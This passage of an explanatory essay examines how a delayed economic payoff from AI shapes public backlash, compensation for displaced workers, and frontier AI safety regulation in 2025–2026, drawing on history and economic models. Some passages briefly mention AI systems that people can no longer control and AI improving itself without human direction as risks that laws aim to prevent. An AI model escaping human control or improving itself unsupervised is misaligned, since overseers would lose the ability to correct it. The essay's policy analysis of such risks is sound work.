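Unlike a trade reform, AI is not put to a vote before firms adopt it, so people form their opinions while the losses are happening. Suppose the technology arrives in the town anyway and ten office workers lose out first. The 50 who remain include 20 future gainers and 30 future losers, so each still expects to lose $400. The rest expect to gain only after more than 20 have lost out, and support then jumps from 40 voters to 79. This extension, which is not in the paper, suggests that opposition would last until half the losses had happened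 and then collapse.

The extension depends on voters knowing that the losses will stop at 40. An accountant who has watched 20 colleagues lose income may reasonably expect a much higher total, and in that case each new loss reduces support.

### Losers, winners and the end of communism

Przeworski (1991) argues in *The political dynamics of economic reform* that market reforms unavoidably reduce consumption for a time. Because the reforms hurt large groups, governments may abandon them, democracy may weaken, or both. Przeworski compared the process to crossing a valley to reach higher hills. Political scientists also call this a J-curve, but theirs traces living standards, not measured productivity.

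In theory, voters who are losing money now have little reason to value a promise of future gains, because a government can't guarantee that it will still be in office when the gains arrive or that it will share them. The losers should also have more reason to organize than the winners, because the losses fall heavily on a few people while the gains are spread thinly across many.

Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that the countries that reformed most after leaving communism had changed leaders more than three times on average by the end of 1995, and the slowest reformers no more than once. This is almost the opposite of the theory's prediction that democracies with frequent elections should reform least. Voters threw out reforming governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but the new governments mostly kept the policies. World Bank reform scores fell only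 twice between 1989 and 1994, each time from 0.9 to 0.8 in some categories.

The deepest reforms did not cause the deepest valleys either.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| Fairly high | 65 | 43% |
| Fairly low | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

Hellman argues that people who gained early from half-finished reforms stopped the rest. In some countries, managers of state firms could buy oil and gas at subsidized prices and sell them abroad at world prices. Freeing all prices would have ended this trade, so the managers supported the first reforms and opposed the later ones. They were few, rich and well connected, and didn't need to win an election to block reform.

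Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, compared the two theories using data from 25 former communist countries. Democracies controlled inflation and restored growth better than other governments when unemployment was low. When it was high, they did as well as other governments on short-term reforms and better on long-term ones. Slantchev concluded that losers did not endanger reform. The study is stronger evidence against Przeworski's theory than for Hellman's, because Slantchev could not measure the early winners' influence directly.

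We should be careful about taking comfort from these countries. Many of their voters had lived through the failure of the old system and wanted to leave it behind, which may be why they tolerated years of hardship. Few people feel that way about the economy before ChatGPT. Hellman's argument may apply better to AI. AI companies and the firms that adopt AI first could welcome the technology and still resist measures that would spread its gains, such as taxes on their profits or rules that help competitors.

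### Machine breakers

Some British workers without a vote protested by breaking machines. The best known were the Luddites, textile workers who rose in 1811–13. Their risings didn't stop the power loom, which spread widely in the 1820s.

The Captain Swing riots of 1830–32 provide better evidence, because historians know where they happened. Farm laborers used to thresh grain by hand through the winter, which could provide half of their income in that season. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Unrest broke out in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, the largest wave of unrest in English history. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

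Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with machines and 13.6 percent of those without. After adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

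Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to estimate the effect. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Farmers in parishes with heavy soil bought fewer machines, and those parishes had been no more or less riotous than others before 1830. If soil affected riots only through the machines, each additional machine caused about 6.4 to 6.6 riots.

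That figure is probably too high, because the records miss most of the machines. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement mentioning one. If the records capture about 11 percent of machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and this rough correction lowers the effect of a single machine to about 0.7 riots, which is still large.

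The link between machines and riots was weaker where workers could find other work. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive because the soil method was too weak to use on half the sample.

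Winter unemployment was about two percentage points higher where threshing machines had spread, but summer unemployment was no different. The increase would look modest in national statistics, but it was accompanied by serious violence because it fell on the same families every winter.

An earlier version of Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* reported that machine adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article omits this finding but cites research linking the riots to the political reforms that followed, including the 1832 act that gave more men the vote.

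### Robots and radical parties

In modern democracies, the reaction has mostly shown up in elections. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the increase in exposure to industrial robots across parts of the United States with each area's shift toward the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. Donald Trump gained more where exposure had risen more. The pattern held after they accounted for offshoring, trade and the local importance of manufacturing, and when they compared places within the same state. To rule out local politics as the cause, they also predicted exposure from each area's older industries and from robot use in other countries.

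They then estimated that if exposure to robots had not risen in the years before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, and she would have won. But Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a very small effect could have reversed the result, as could many other things. Because the Democrats held the White House in 2016, the study also can't separate a vote against the party in power from a vote for a radical candidate.

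Evidence from Western Europe is useful here because it covers many elections under governments of different parties. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 countries between 1993 and 2016. To measure each voter's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs the person would probably have held before automation, and combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. They did not use voters' present jobs because a worker who had moved from a car plant to a warehouse would seem unaffected by robots.

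People more exposed to industrial robot adoption were more likely to support nationalist and radical-right parties, according to *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021). The result held after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. Exposed voters also felt worse off, were less satisfied with government and democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics, as Anelli and colleagues had found earlier.

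These voters did not have to blame robots for their situation, and they supported parties better known for other causes. A backlash against automation can therefore hurt a governing party or change a country's immigration policy without slowing the technology down. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, while young graduates seem to have lost the most to AI so far, and they may react differently.

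### Dislike without urgency

More Americans dislike AI than like it, but few vote on it. About 26 percent of voters feel positive about AI and 46 percent feel negative, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, a Council on Foreign Relations article. Only 10 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI. In October 2026, the polling group AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Yet when Fox News asked voters in April to name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent said AI.

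McGuire still predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. The prediction depends on AI capabilities continuing to double about every four months and on the disruption affecting voters personally. Capabilities may improve that quickly, but their effects on ordinary workplaces have so far come much more slowly.

Political economist Andrew Hall expects a real backlash only after large job losses. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), he says a backlash involves concrete demands for punitive policies as well as anxiety. He predicts that one will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI.

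Hall admits the two points are arbitrary. They come from estimates that each one-point rise in unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote, so a two-point rise would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from recessions, when output falls too. Nobody knows how voters would treat a president if unemployment rose while the economy boomed. They might be angrier than in a recession, because they could see other people getting rich.

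With unemployment at 4.0 percent, Hall's threshold would now be 6 percent, which would mean about 3.4 million more people out of work. Hall cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists expected unemployment of about 5 percent. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected 6 percent in 2030, which would only just reach the threshold.

The unemployment rate may also be a poor guide to voters' reactions. It doesn't capture graduates who settle for jobs below their training, even though their parents see it happening. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by what happens to people like themselves. The economist George Stigler found in 1973 that economic downturns change the votes of far more people than they directly affect. Both suggest that a backlash could begin before unemployment has risen by two percentage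 points.

In *AIPolitics 15*, a May 2026 reply to Hall, Saunders agrees that mass job losses have not arrived but argues that a cultural and political backlash has already begun. Saunders cites writers who now describe an "AI populism" and AI companies that have changed their political strategy in response. This is weak evidence about voters, who might not share the concerns of journalists and lobbyists.

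### Data centers on the ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

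The votes meet part of Hall's definition of a backlash, since they were concrete demands for restrictions. But they are poor evidence of what voters think about AI, because such measures mostly reach the ballot where people already object to a project. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom both Hall and Saunders cite, thinks any large construction project attracts this kind of opposition. Saunders takes the argument seriously but is not fully convinced.

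A data center's neighbors bear its local costs and gain no more from AI than anyone else, so voting no was a reasonable choice even for someone who likes AI. Fernandez and Rodrik's theory isn't needed to explain the results, because there was little uncertainty about who would lose. A town can also keep a data center out in a single vote, but it can't use a ballot measure to make a company hire junior accountants.

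### What politicians propose

Elected politicians mostly talk about getting more out of AI, not about compensating the people it hurts. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to work. The model's classifications matched a human reader's about 98 percent of the time.

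Speeches about AI and work still made up well under 1 percent of all speeches in 2026, but the share of AI speeches that mentioned work rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in early 2026. Politicians proposed four kinds of response.

| Response to AI's effect on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI and helping firms adopt it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% |
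| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating workers who lose out | 2.3% |

The parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Between 80 and 86 percent of speeches by conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats described it each way about equally often. Governing parties were more positive than opposition parties.

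Voters exposed to robots have moved toward radical right parties, but in the speeches these parties sound much like mainstream conservatives. People who lose work to AI may also vote for them without getting any policy on AI in return.

Politicians rarely talk about compensation, and Chueri and Törnberg suggest this may be because the people losing out are still too few to organize. Many of these countries also have unemployment insurance and other support, so politicians may see no need to propose more. The 2.3 percent measures what politicians talk about, not how much help workers would get.

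Workers who see no party taking up their cause can still resist at work. Quiet refusal may be more common than open protest because it is easy and needs no organization. The best-known evidence of resistance at work is Writer's survey on sabotage. But Writer sells AI to businesses and may win customers if employers seem to be struggling to introduce it, so its survey is weak evidence of how common quiet refusal is.

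### Paying the losers

In the town of 100 voters, compensation could change the result of the vote. If the 60 gainers paid each of the 40 losers the full $2,000 they lost, each gainer would give up $1,333 and still be $667 better off. An office worker would then have a one-in-three chance of gaining $667 and no chance of losing, so the whole town should vote yes.

Partial compensation might not be enough. If the town replaced half of each loss, an office worker would have one chance in three of gaining $1,333 and two chances in three of losing $1,000, so she would still lose money on average. She would break even on average if the town replaced three-quarters of each loss. Gainers would then pay $1,000 each and keep $1,000, while losers would be $500 worse off. Voters who fear losses more than they value gains would want more than three-quarters.

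Wage insurance, one form of partial compensation, covers part of the difference between a displaced worker's old pay and the lower pay of a new job. In the invented economy near the start of this history, 10,000 people lost their jobs and later earned $10,000 a year less than before. Covering half the drop would cost $50 million a year. The government would have to spend about $300 million before productivity rose in year 8, but from then on the economy would produce roughly $1 billion more each year. If the gains arrive, the delay justifies borrowing to pay the compensation rather than refusing it.

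Wage insurance doesn't cover many of the people who seem to be losing most from AI. A 23-year-old who never got a first job in accounting has no earlier salary to insure. Income support could help that person, and so could policies that keep employment high, such as lowering interest rates or increasing public spending when hiring weakens. The threshing-machine evidence supports employment policies over income support, since workers near manufacturing towns rioted much less.

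There is less evidence that income support prevents unrest. In a research summary by the American Economic Association, Voth argues that societies need welfare systems if they want people to accept labor-saving technology. That is a reasonable inference from the riots, but they are not a test of it. England already had poor relief in 1830, though it was under strain, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure how discontent with it affected the unrest.

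Opinion research summarized by Chueri and Törnberg finds that workers at risk from automation tend to want compensation, but not necessarily spending on skills. In parliament, however, politicians mentioned training nine times as often as compensation. Colantone, who has studied robots and voting in Europe, points out in a Bocconi University article that firms that adopt robots tend to succeed, so governments can tax them to help workers and regions. Import competition, by contrast, often destroyed whole industrial districts.

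AI companies have offered to share some of their gains. In a 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic suggested wealth funds, taxes on computing power and aid for displaced workers modeled on an American program for people who lose jobs to trade. Under Hellman's theory, early winners would resist such measures. The companies may be sincere, or they may hope to settle the terms while the losers are still unorganized.

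Hall doubts that these offers can keep support. Americans won the New Deal through strikes and mass movements, and Hall thinks people who had no part in making a bargain are unlikely to feel bound by it. Hall expects that once job losses are severe, they will demand bans on AI in some industries and much higher taxes than the companies have proposed.

Instead, Hall suggests that AI companies commit now to share profits and compensate workers if unemployment passes a set level. This would cost them nothing if the losses never came. It would also partly solve Przeworski's problem, because workers would not have to trust a promise made by a government that might soon be out of office.

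The trigger would need a measure that both companies and workers accept, and economists can't yet agree on how many jobs AI has taken. A trigger tied to the unemployment rate could also not go off when firms stop hiring beginners. AI companies hold much of the relevant data, and Saunders cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI stopped internal research on several subjects, including long-run economic forecasts. If that is right, a company that would have to pay compensation also controls some of the evidence of whether it owes any.

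## What the delay does to AI safety regulation

Frontier safety rules are meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, help with making a biological weapon, or a system that people can no longer control. A slow economic payoff affects who wants these rules, what they want them to cover, and how many elections the rules have to survive, though it doesn't directly make any of the harms more or less likely.

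Voters angry about jobs and electricity bills might help safety laws pass, or they might take up lawmakers' time with other subjects. Governments impatient for growth might loosen the rules, and each new government might undo the last one's work. There were signs of all four effects in 2025 and 2026, but in Washington, fear of AI-assisted hacking seems to have contributed more to new safety measures than economic anger did.

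### Anger that helps safety laws pass

The risk of an AI catastrophe is a weak election issue on its own. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, last among its worries about AI. Job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked fairly high. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that safety campaigners will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who have these everyday worries.

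Suppose 30 of 100 senators would vote for safety tests on new AI models, and a different 35 would vote to make data centers pay for their own power lines. Each bill would fail on its own, but a single bill that does both could pass with 65 votes if neither group objects to the other's half.

Some politicians already raise AI's disruptive costs and its safety risks together. In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on November 19, the Colorado Democrat told the candidates for Senate majority leader that AI was removing entry-level jobs, that families feared higher energy bills and that farmers worried about water. He also asked for outside testing of AI models and protection against cyber and biological attacks, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing them.

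The letter was part of a leadership contest, so it shows what an ambitious Democrat thought would appeal to colleagues rather than what Congress will pass. Timing is a bigger problem for the theory, because Andrew Hall expects a real backlash only after unemployment rises by about two percentage points, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might appear years earlier. McGuire also warns that pressure keeps building while Congress puts off serious legislation. The eventual law could then be a hasty response to a crisis, one that protects people poorly and still damages American companies.

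### Anger that goes to other laws

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, opposes building a popular movement for AI safety. According to Transformer, he thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He expects a movement that takes on everybody's complaints to end up abandoning the issue of catastrophic risk.

In the Senate example, suppose AI companies decide that paying for power lines is worth it, and persuade 20 more senators to support that half of the bill. That half now has 55 votes without the safety tests. The 35 senators who cared about electricity bills have what they wanted and no longer need the other 30.

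The measures that angry voters want would mostly do little to prevent severe harm. When a town blocks a data center, the company can build it somewhere else. McGuire notes that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national halt to construction. That would do more, because companies need more computing power to train more capable models, but they could still train dangerous models in the data centers they already have.

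Rules that cover only the firms using AI could even make it less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general AI system and a second firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both do some safety work, and customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, each firm's profit is:

profit = share of revenue × price of safety × final safety − cost × (own safety work)²

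Suppose the firms split the revenue equally, customers pay $2 for each unit of safety, and the cost factor is $1. Each firm does half a unit of safety work and earns $0.75, and the product ends up with one unit. A regulator then requires the firm that adapts the system to reach 0.9 units. The AI company can now do no safety work, because the other firm must do all 0.9 units to stay in business. The AI company's profit rises to $0.90, the other firm's falls to $0.09, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

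If the regulator instead requires 0.6 units from the AI company and 1.1 from the finished product, safety rises to 1.1 and the firms' combined profit rises from $1.50 to $1.59. This example uses invented numbers and a fixed revenue split, whereas the firms in the paper bargain over the split. The model also treats safety as one quantity, so it is a poor guide to whether a weak rule on hiring software would make an AI company spend less on preventing biological attacks.

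Lawmakers can also work on more than one subject at a time. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by McGuire's count, many about matters other than frontier models. California and New York still passed laws on frontier models that year. The public already ranks existential risk last, so advocates for reducing it may have little to lose by joining a larger coalition.

### Governments in a hurry

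A government that has promised growth from AI and sees little of it may look for obstacles to remove, and rules are easier to change than firms' habits. Rachel Reeves, when she was Britain's chancellor, said she wanted the country to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7 group of rich economies, according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* The article attributes this enthusiasm to Britain's weak growth.

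Europe is the clearest example of loosening. In its "digital omnibus" of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, the rules could be delayed until August 2028. The Commission said that technical standards were not ready and that it wanted to reduce costs for businesses.

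It did not ask to postpone the separate duties of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. We would expect this if the aim was faster adoption, because a bank that wants to use AI to assess loans has to comply with the high-risk rules itself, while the duties for the most capable models apply to a few developers.

The American record fits this explanation less well. President Trump rolled back the previous administration's AI safety rules on his first day in office (TIME, 2026), but his stated goal was American dominance in AI. ChatGPT was only two years old, so people had had little time to become impatient for the payoff.

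### Rules that change with elections

Both superpowers supported nuclear power in the 1950s, but it now supplies only a small share of the world's energy. In his 2025 essay *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Leicht blamed politics for this and expected AI to be at least as vulnerable. The AI industry had allied itself with the Republicans, and he warned that Democrats would return to power wanting to undo whatever Republicans had done. He thought fear of losing work to AI could unite them.

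Leicht illustrates this fear with the American dockworkers' union, which in 2024 stopped ports from automating, even though dockworkers are few and the whole country would have gained. Office workers are richer and more numerous than dockworkers, and they live all over the country. In a 2026 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he argued that even a small amount of unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, especially if it hits junior office workers.

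Accidents can shift opinion even faster than elections do. Growth in American nuclear power stalled after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the Soviet Union became more cautious after Chernobyl. Leicht concludes that people who want AI to advance quickly should care a great deal about preventing disasters.

A long wait for the gains leaves more time for political control to change. If AI follows the personal computer's timetable, four presidential elections will pass between the first losses and the broad gains. If each has an even chance of changing the party in power, the chance that one party holds the White House throughout is 1 in 16. A company that expects the next president to cancel a safety rule has less reason to spend money complying with it.

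The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks, because American utilities were already canceling reactors before Three Mile Island. Construction costs had risen, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had forecast. Politics probably added to the industry's problems.

Hellman's evidence from the former communist countries also counts against the argument, since new governments there mostly kept the reforms that their predecessors had lost office over. How long a rule lasts also depends on its form. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, but repealing a statute takes a legislative majority, so the laws in California and New York may outlast several presidents.

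### What moved governments in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the most likely main driver of each decision, based on officials' stated reasons and on events shortly before it.

| Decision | Effect on frontier safety rules | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws, 2025 | Created them | Fear of severe harm |
| European Commission proposal, November 2025 | Left them in place | Growth hopes |
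| White House order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Put state rules at risk | Growth hopes |
| White House order on frontier models, June 2026 | Set up voluntary testing | Cyber threats |
| Bipartisan House draft, June 2026 | Would add audits but freeze state laws | Growth hopes and fear of severe harm |
| Senate Democrats' plans, November 2026 | Would require outside testing | Cyber threats and economic grievances |
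| Britain's call for international principles, November 2026 | Would come before a domestic law | Fear of losing control of AI |

California's governor vetoed a broader bill on catastrophic harm in 2024, and the 2025 law was a narrower successor. Both state laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither deals with jobs or data centers, so economic anger probably had little to do with their passage.

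Attempts to override state laws began with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The White House then tried an executive order that December. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law concerns discrimination by algorithms, not severe harm, but a successful lawsuit could encourage challenges to the frontier laws.

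In June 2026 the same administration moved toward oversight when the president signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before releasing them. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration over how much advanced models could speed up cyberattacks. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the order as a sharp reversal.

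Hopes for growth still shaped the order. Trump had pulled an earlier version over worries that it would make American companies less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The final order prohibits mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they still had not published it. Because the framework is voluntary and unpublished, it is hard for outsiders to check.

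Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would override state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the subtitle of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft is the closest American example of other grievances hindering a frontier safety rule, but critics mainly objected to the freeze on state laws, not the audits.

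The AI industry then tried to influence who would write the next law. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that political groups funded by the crypto and AI industries spent $250 million on the midterms. Crypto accounted for $170 million of this, leaving about $80 million for AI. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups backed also lost. Republicans lost in many places that year, however, so the AI groups may simply have backed the losing party.

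Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the results don't distinguish fear of powerful AI from anger about electricity bills. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' victories partly to data centers.

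Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, published a plan soon afterwards that cited recent cyber disruptions. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the plan would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create. The plan also covers how data centers affect household costs. Economic anger seems to have given Democrats a reason to prioritize AI, while most of the argument for testing models rests on hacking. None of this is law yet, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

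On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His warning was about safety, but hopes for growth may partly explain why he put international principles first, since a country that regulates alone might lose investment to its rivals.

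### Whether safety rules lengthen the wait

Frontier safety rules like these would hardly delay the economic gains. If the government takes 30 days to examine each new model, the models firms use will always be a month older than they could have been. This delay does not accumulate from one model to the next, and a month is about 1 percent of even the eight-year lag estimated for computers. Most firms are already much more than a month behind the frontier.

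Rules on uses of AI can cause much longer delays, and so can uncertainty about what the rules will be. University of Toronto economist Gans (2024) cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell 35 percent after it appeared that manufacturers' legal liability might be extended. If hospitals and AI companies don't know who will pay when a diagnostic tool makes a mistake, they may wait for a court to decide.

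Rules can also shorten the delay by giving buyers a reason to trust AI products. Epic's sepsis tool did poorly in hospitals, and it might have damaged doctors' confidence less if someone outside the company had tested it first. Leicht argues that a disaster could set adoption back by years. It is hard to measure how much a rule speeds up adoption this way, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

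Some economists think a slower rollout would be valuable in itself. Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an Argentine economist quoted in the Irish Times, argues that two economies can reach the same level of technology with very different amounts of permanent harm, depending on whether firms adopt AI faster than workers can move to other jobs.

### When slow adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model whether it ever makes sense to slow the adoption of a promising technology. Every industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster and define broadly enough to include mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

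For an industry equally suited to both technologies, it is best for society to adopt the new one only when:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the industry's yearly output with the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous. λ is the chance each year that the disaster happens if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the industry is stuck once it happens. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is this year's gain from switching, and the right side is the expected cost of getting stuck.

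Suppose the old technology produces $100 million a year and the new one $120 million, a gain of $20 million. Damage would be three times the new technology's output. The other values are from Acemoglu and Lensman, with λ at 5 percent, η at 50 percent, ρ at 4 percent, g_O at 2 percent and g_N at 2.6 percent. A stuck industry loses the old technology's future output, worth $5 billion, and suffers net damage worth about $17 billion. If there is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, the expected cost of switching is about $55 million a year, which exceeds the gain, so the industry should wait. If the chance is 2 percent, the expected cost falls to about $11 million a year and the industry should switch.

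Each year without a disaster lowers the probability of danger, but only slowly. Starting from the 20 percent that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, that probability takes about 16 years to fall to 10 percent and 50 years to fall to 2 percent.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, the industry should wait even at 2 percent, because the damage would grow faster too and the expected cost would be about $63 million. The next table shows the result for the whole economy, with damage ranging from one to five times output across industries. The dates come from solving the model's equations and agree with the paper's figures of about 40 and almost 60 years for full adoption.

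| | New technology improves 2.6% a year | 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First industry should adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half should have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All should have adopted | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| All adopt if firms bear only part of the damage | Year 31 | Year 40 |

The faster technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every industry. Without regulation, firms adopt too early because they ignore the damage to other people. A uniform tax on using the technology would slow adoption by all firms but could not change the order in which they adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a longer record of safe use.

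The key assumption is that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, so it can learn by waiting. If problems appear only in use, as with the sepsis tool, a society that waits 18 years learns nothing and loses 18 years of gains. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people may learn from early use, and they suggest trying the technology in a few industries first. Gans reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 commentary and also proposed making AI adoption easier to reverse.

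The result on faster growth also depends on damage being larger than the technology's output. When damage is small, a faster-growing technology should spread faster. Nobody knows the true numbers, so the dates in the table are illustrations, not recommendations.

The model is more useful for thinking about AI in schools or courts than about the safety of frontier AI. In it, harm rises with the number of industries that use the technology, but one person with a dangerous AI model could cause a disaster while most firms are using AI only for simple tasks such as summarizing meetings. Slower adoption would do little to prevent that, and testing AI models before release would do more.

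### The early rules for electricity

Electricity also caused visible harm long before most people gained from it. In the 1880s, companies strung high-voltage wires over the streets of New York, and several people died in public view. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Electric Murder". The city ordered companies to bury the wires, and some sued to block the order. In the winter of 1889–90, most of the city's electricity was off for a time, and New Yorkers celebrated the new year largely by candle and gas light.

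Accidents and fear of fire drove these rules. Economic grievances hardly mattered, since craftsmen's share of factory jobs had not yet begun to fall noticeably. Insurers did as much as governments to create them. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published standards for wiring in 1881, and insurers charged less for buildings that met them. Engineers and insurers agreed on a national code in 1897, and a testing laboratory began listing approved devices the next year. In Britain, Parliament asked a society of electrical engineers for fire-safety rules in 1882.

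There is little sign that these wiring codes delayed the productivity gains from electricity. Old plants and the late arrival of cheap power explain the lag well enough without them. Safer wiring may even have helped electricity spread into homes, though there is no way to test this.

Some other rules could have caused long delays. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths in New York to argue for prohibiting alternating current, which his competitors sold. Cheap long-distance power later depended on alternating current, so a ban would have kept that power from many factories. Gas companies also encouraged the public's fear of electricity, although gas lamps caused more fires and deaths. After a serious AI accident, companies could similarly use public fear to push for rules against their competitors.

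Britain's most damaging rule was about ownership. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let towns buy out private suppliers after 21 years, which discouraged investors, and Parliament doubled the period in 1888. Later state action helped. A public board began building a national grid after 1926, and Britain caught up with the best American practice within about nine years.

AI may also be harder to give up than electricity was. New York could switch off most of its power for part of a winter because it still had gas lamps and people who knew how to use them. A company that has rebuilt its work around AI may not be able to switch it off if it no longer employs anyone who remembers the old way.

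## What the delay does to races between companies and countries

A gain is worth less today the longer it takes to arrive. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $100 that arrives in 8 years is worth about $68 now, because $68 invested at 5 percent grows to about $100 in that time. The same $100 is worth about $48 if it takes 15 years and $14 if it takes 40. The lag was 8 years for industries that invested in computers, 15 for the personal computer and 40 for electricity, so a slow payoff weakens the economic case for rushing AI.

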